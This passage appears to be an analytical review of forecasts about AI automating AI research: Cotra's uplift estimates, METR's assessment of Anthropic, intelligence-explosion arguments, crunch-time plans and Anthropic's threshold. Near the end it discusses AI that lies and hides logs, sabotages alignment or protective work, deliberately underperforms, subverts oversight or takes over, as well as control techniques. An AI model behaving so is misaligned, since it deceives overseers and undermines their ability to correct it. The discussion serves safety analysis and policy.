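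How much this adds depends on how fast research effort had been growing. If it had been doubling every year, effort would have to be about 1.7 times as large to make up for nine months of missing growth. Labour would have to supply the whole increase, so it would need to grow by a factor of about 2.8, the square of that. This would raise an uplift of 6.3 to nearly 18. If effort had been growing more slowly, or the acceleration were shorter, the result could easily be close to Cotra's 10. She says that substantially more or less is plausible.

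Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. They think, read, type and do everything else ten times faster. This would usually help more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research tenfold, however many people it hired.

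Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate of 10. The match supports her estimate less than it seems to, because her method can produce 5 or 20 about as easily as 10. Staff may also overestimate the uplift, or report only how much faster they write code, which is just part of research. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. His estimate is a lower bound for an earlier period, so it is compatible with both an uplift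 of 10 and the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3.

### Superintelligence within a year?

According to the subtitle of Cotra's post, if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She expects that better AI will, by default, speed up researchers more and more. A simplified example shows how much depends on this compounding. At double speed, a company makes a year's worth of progress at its old pace in six months. If that progress doubles the pace again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and any number of such steps fits within a single year. If each step raises the pace by only a fifth, they fit within three years. If the pace stays at double, there is no explosion, and each calendar year brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

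METR's public figures don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth. They compare one period with another, but the extrapolation depends on how much the pace rises for each gain in capability, which is why it should be treated as naive. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model that gives superintelligence in about a year, but the model assumes that software improvements can sustain the explosion without more chips.

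"Superintelligence" is also a slippery term, as Cotra wrote in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), and it is hard to say how capable such a system would be without naming things it could do in the world. She proposed measuring progress in physical technology instead, by asking how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. A forecast of superintelligence within a year doesn't answer that question, because it concerns only software.

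A forecast of full automation doesn't have to assume that AI progress will accelerate further. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line and projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. When they instead extrapolated the uplift that staff report, they projected mid-2028.

Tom Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, draws the same distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He found METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI R&D, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He found it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. For that to happen on a fixed stock of chips, better AI must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort,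 and the extra effort must produce better AI. The combined gain from these steps must be large enough to make each round faster than the last.

### Does better AI supply more research labour?

Davidson changed his mind most on this point. A moderate rise in the capability index seems to have accompanied a large rise in useful research labour.

This may not continue as the remaining work changes. Developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks where success takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction, an example given in Newsroom America. AECI mostly measures checkable work. If models keep improving at that work but not at research judgment, the decisions left to people will limit the pace, and the uplift could rise quickly to 10 and then much more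 slowly.

### Does more labour help without more chips?

Someone who works ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. If experiments take up a quarter of a project's time and the company can't run them any faster, even infinitely fast researchers would finish the project only four times as fast. The Cobb–Douglas function in Cotra's calculation has no such limit, because it lets a company make up for any shortage of chips with enough labour. This makes an explosion more likely in the calculation.

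Some economists hold a strict version of this objection, in which the scarcer of compute and research labour limits progress and adding more of the other hardly helps. Davidson thinks the past year rules that out, because Anthropic's progress doubled when its research labour grew faster than before but its compute did not. He still thinks compute could plausibly become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more likely version of the objection. His argument depends on AI having caused the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right that a new training method caused it, Anthropic has not yet tested whether a great deal of extra labour is useful without extra chips.

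Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers the objection by pointing out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Training a new model can take months, which would slow each round of the loop, but more efficient algorithms can shorten training too.

This reply works less well for algorithms that depend on scale. Some improvements help only when a company trains a model with far more compute than before, so small experiments would never reveal them. If much of the past decade's progress was of this kind, it relied on the growing supply of chips, and AI researchers with a fixed supply would find much less. Davidson takes this possibility seriously but weighs it against METR's finding that no foreseeable bottleneck stands in the way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building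 AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that this finding covers the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a year without one would be too short to settle what happens after full automation. Companies will also keep buying chips, so assuming a fixed supply is too pessimistic.

### Do the discoveries run out?

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research effort then leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency, each doubling comes faster than the last. If it leads to less than one, progress slows down because the easy discoveries run out faster than the workforce grows.

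Forethought tried to find out which is true by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months, according to an informal estimate, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell. Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months for both training and running models. It concluded that this probably outpaced the growth in research effort, so the loop would overcome diminishing returns. The first AI systems to fully automate AI research could then lead to far more advanced ones within months.

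The comparison probably overstates the strength of the feedback loop. Forethought measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field, but the computing power available for their experiments was also growing quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers must be due to the additional chips, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips would stay the same. But Forethought's figure also understates progress, because it counts only efficiency and leaves out new abilities such as following instructions, which may have mattered more.

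METR's assessment adds a little evidence here. Davidson thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. He points out that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up, but doubt that AI supplied the labour, have to conclude that a given amount of research effort now achieves more than it used to. That is right about the past year, but one very productive training method is weak evidence that the next doubling of effort will achieve as much, since reinforcement learning may have been one of the easier discoveries.

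People who follow this closely still disagree, though less than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. Davidson thinks it could still go either way. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he says, automating AI R&D would make it two to three times faster, and he doesn't think the world can handle that either.

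## What to do before and after the milestone

Cotra proposes responding to such a large acceleration by using the AIs that cause it to protect people from the AIs that come next. She explained the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She focused on what she calls crunch time, the short period between the automation of AI R&D and the arrival of AI too powerful to control. She thinks it might last only about twelve months if nobody slows it down.

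### Finding out in time

The plan depends on people outside the AI companies knowing that crunch time has begun. Companies usually publish a model's benchmark scores when they release it. Cotra proposes that they publish their best internal scores every three months, even if they have released nothing, because a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. METR's work at Anthropic has since shown how much this can matter. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

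Cotra doesn't expect benchmarks alone to make anyone sound an alarm, because models soon reach the top of each one and researchers then build a harder one. She would also ask companies how they use AI internally. She would rather know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, with little human involvement, than hear chief executives announce that AI writes 90% of their code. That share would show how capable the AI is and how far people defer to it. Deference matters because progress can't become extremely fast while people still have to approve everything. Companies could also give some teams a new model before others and compare the teams' output. The clearest signal would be researchers making discoveries faster, though it would come late.

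Companies have reasons to keep such figures private, since a fast rate of discovery would encourage competitors to copy them and a slow one would disappoint investors. Cotra also wants companies to report their worst cases of misaligned behaviour, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs, but reporting these would be embarrassing. A third party could publish industry averages, but there are so few companies that outsiders might guess each one's figures.

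Wiblin suggested that a government agency could demand the information in confidence. Cotra thought this was better than nothing but preferred publication. An agency with a few dozen staff might not understand unfamiliar evidence quickly enough, and its warning, like rumours at parties in San Francisco, might not persuade anyone to make sacrifices. She pictures a public argument in which experts who had dismissed the idea examine the data themselves. Kelsey Piper has since suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, a proposal Mowshowitz supports.

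Some preparations can't wait for a warning. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should start with whatever the AIs of crunch time will be worst placed to do, which is mostly things that take a long time, because those AIs will think faster and understand the situation better than anyone does now. Her main example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, since AI that can help design a pathogen may arrive before AI that can run a factory. Political ideas also take years to spread, and few governments would think of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down and devote computing power to defence if nobody had discussed one beforehand. Cotra also wants governments to start using AI now, so that regulators can keep up with the companies they regulate.

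### Redirecting AI labour

By default, a company that had just automated its research would put nearly all its AI labour into making better AI. Cotra would move as much of it as possible to four other kinds of work:

- alignment, so that today's AIs and each generation they help to build are honest and do what people ask;
- cyber defence, which means finding and fixing flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers use the same AI to find them;
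- biological defence, including faster detection of new pathogens and faster production of treatments and protective equipment;
- collective decisions, where AI might help people establish the facts and find compromises that opposing sides can accept.

Cotra defends relying on AI to solve the problems AI creates, though it sounds circular, arguing that people have often used a technology against its own dangers. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police also have cars. She concedes that people had more than twelve months to work out how to police cars.

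Wiblin asked why people shouldn't simply pause when the warning comes. Cotra thinks a pause is compatible with her proposal, because the share of AI labour that goes into further AI progress can be anywhere between 100% and zero, and a full pause means zero. She would like a one-year transition to take ten or twenty years instead, and would use the extra time for protective work. But she wouldn't stop for ten years and then start again, because progress might jump when the pause ended. She would rather advance gradually, especially if the next models could be much better at biological defence without being much harder to control.

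Charitable funders would have to change as well. In the interview, Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for people's salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might pay for access to AI models or for the chips to run them. But the leading company might not sell access to its best model, even to a funder that planned to spend billions on it. Cotra expects competition to prevent this at the start of crunch time, but she is unsure about later. The price of computing might also soar, which a funder could hedge against by owning chips or shares in chipmakers. It would also need a faster way to make decisions. At Open Philanthropy, a grant typically began with a junior employee who had to convince two to four layers of managers, and Cotra doubted that anyone would commit a billion dollars that way.

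### Where the plan could fail

The plan needs a window of at least several months in which AI is very useful but people can still control it. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. Events since the interview fit Cotra's assumption fairly well. If METR is right, AI has contributed to a large acceleration at Anthropic while people were still doing essential parts of the research, so people have had some time to notice. This is only weak evidence about how long the window would last after full automation.

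AIs also have to gain the useful skills before the dangerous ones. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AIs might become brilliant at AI R&D and remain poor at everything else, until they happened on a design that could learn anything quickly. People would then have months of warning but no AI that could help them. She takes some comfort because much of safety research closely resembles other machine-learning research, and her friends in the field were already getting large speed-ups. A company could also use AIs that are good at AI R&D to improve their weaker skills. She is more worried about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, where success is hard to measure. AIs may also be weak at safety research itself, since designing evaluations is a large part of it and the models did this badly in METR's November tests.

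People must also be able to rely on the AIs' work. Checking everything would slow the work down, but checking too little could give misaligned AIs a chance to take over. Wiblin thought this was a special problem for alignment research, since an AI that wanted power would sabotage any attempt to correct it. Cotra disagreed, arguing that such an AI would have the same reason to do bad work on biological defence or on helping people reason better, because success at either would make a takeover harder. She was fairly optimistic that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from AI that may be untrustworthy, would succeed with early systems.

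If those techniques failed, misaligned AIs might help with AI R&D but deliberately hold back on all protective work. In the interview, Cotra hoped that the public would then hear about it, which could lead to a policy change that slowed AI down. She thought the situation would be bad even with a long slowdown, because people would have to solve the problems without AI's help.

Cotra believes the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't redirect much labour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include AI's help in their published safety plans, but she said in the interview that they had made no real quantitative claims about how much of their AI labour would go to safety. With competitors close behind, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 to safety. Wiblin wondered whether companies could agree to spend half their computing power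 on safety. Cotra expected such a contract to raise antitrust problems. A legal requirement would need inspectors who could tell which projects really were safety research, and she doubted that governments had them. She would prefer companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety as their AIs improve, so that they never have to make one enormous change under pressure.

### Can anyone tell when it happens?

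Cotra's plan also requires someone to recognise that crunch time has started. The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that the automation of AI research will be one recognisable event. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he argues that it has in some sense already begun and that nearly all of it will happen out of public view. The public might miss even a dramatic acceleration, just as someone by a road who sees one car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300 may notice only that both were very fast. Commentators could then conclude that automated research had been hype. Ball also thinks the internal politics that decide which projects get computing power will be much harder to automate than coding, so people could still be making some of the main decisions long after AI does most of the work.

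This is a good objection to waiting for full automation before acting. METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated R&D. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI R&D by the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

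The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to Cotra's full automation. The other is what the policy calls dramatic acceleration, when Anthropic makes two years' worth of normal progress in one. The company has to compare its pace with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little and the fastest it has sustained without AI's help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will bring further acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

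In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private report that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, according to Zinner, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

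On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have met it already, judging by METR's assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

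Cotra's reading was reasonable, but the evidence she cited didn't settle the matter. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average over a long earlier period, but the policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress without AI's help. Brinsa points out that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. Against a faster baseline, the speed-up might be less than 2. Anthropic's own determination avoids this problem by relying on expectations, but outsiders can't assess it. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had redacted such forecasts from METR's report.

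Almost four months passed between the date by which METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold and the date on which Anthropic said it had. A similar delay after full automation would use up about a third of a twelve-month crunch time. Zinner also found that Anthropic had changed a related warning in the prospectus. In October the company said it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. So Ball is right that the event can be hard to recognise, even for the company where it happens.

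Meeting the threshold also obliges Anthropic to do less than the name "dramatic acceleration" might suggest. Zinner lists the company's plans:

- record all critical AI development activity, and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems;
- carry out ambitious security research;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, by studying their internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour;
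- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined;
- describe its progress in risk reports, which outsiders review.

These measures would help with Cotra's worry about whether people can rely on AI's work. But they don't specify how much AI labour should move from capabilities to safety, which is where she thinks the plan is most likely to fail. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following on its own. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still evaluating the implications.

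### Tracking many measures

Chan and colleagues would track more than a dozen measures, since none is reliable alone but a combination can be informative. They want companies to compare how much AI is speeding up safety research and capabilities research. Companies would also record how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions AI makes, how often AI systems try to subvert human oversight, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of staff. If AI were making more of the important decisions while people were finding more defects in its work, for example, that would be a serious warning even if progress had not doubled.

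Many of these measures concern oversight, which a threshold based on the pace of progress leaves out. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if progress doesn't speed up, for instance if a company cuts its research staff and those who remain lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Cotra would rather have the information published, but Chan and colleagues think companies might share some of it only with auditors or government officials.

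More data might not end the disagreement about where automation leads. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a basic limit on its intelligence, while those who expect rapid progress see poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI automates more research tasks, one side expects it to automate the rest sooner, and the other replies that those tasks were the easy ones.

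This problem is worse because the evidence may come late. Toner and colleagues rank the work of AI research from lowest to highest as engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that there may be little sign of progress in them until shortly before full automation. The participants still wanted companies to collect more data. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for it.

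The response to METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports the workshop's conclusion. Davidson and the AI Futures Project, who already took rapid automation seriously, came to expect it sooner, while nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for the speed-up. But part of their disagreement comes from missing evidence, and publishing what Anthropic redacted could narrow it even if it didn't change anyone's general outlook.

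A company that only tracks a long list of measures still has to decide when to act, and under pressure from competitors it can always point to a figure that still looks fine. Setting a threshold commits the company in advance, but people can argue for months about whether the threshold has been reached. Cotra suggests that companies steadily raise the share of AI labour they give to safety. The exact date of the milestone would then matter less, because much of the shift would already have happened. She did not propose figures for the schedule.
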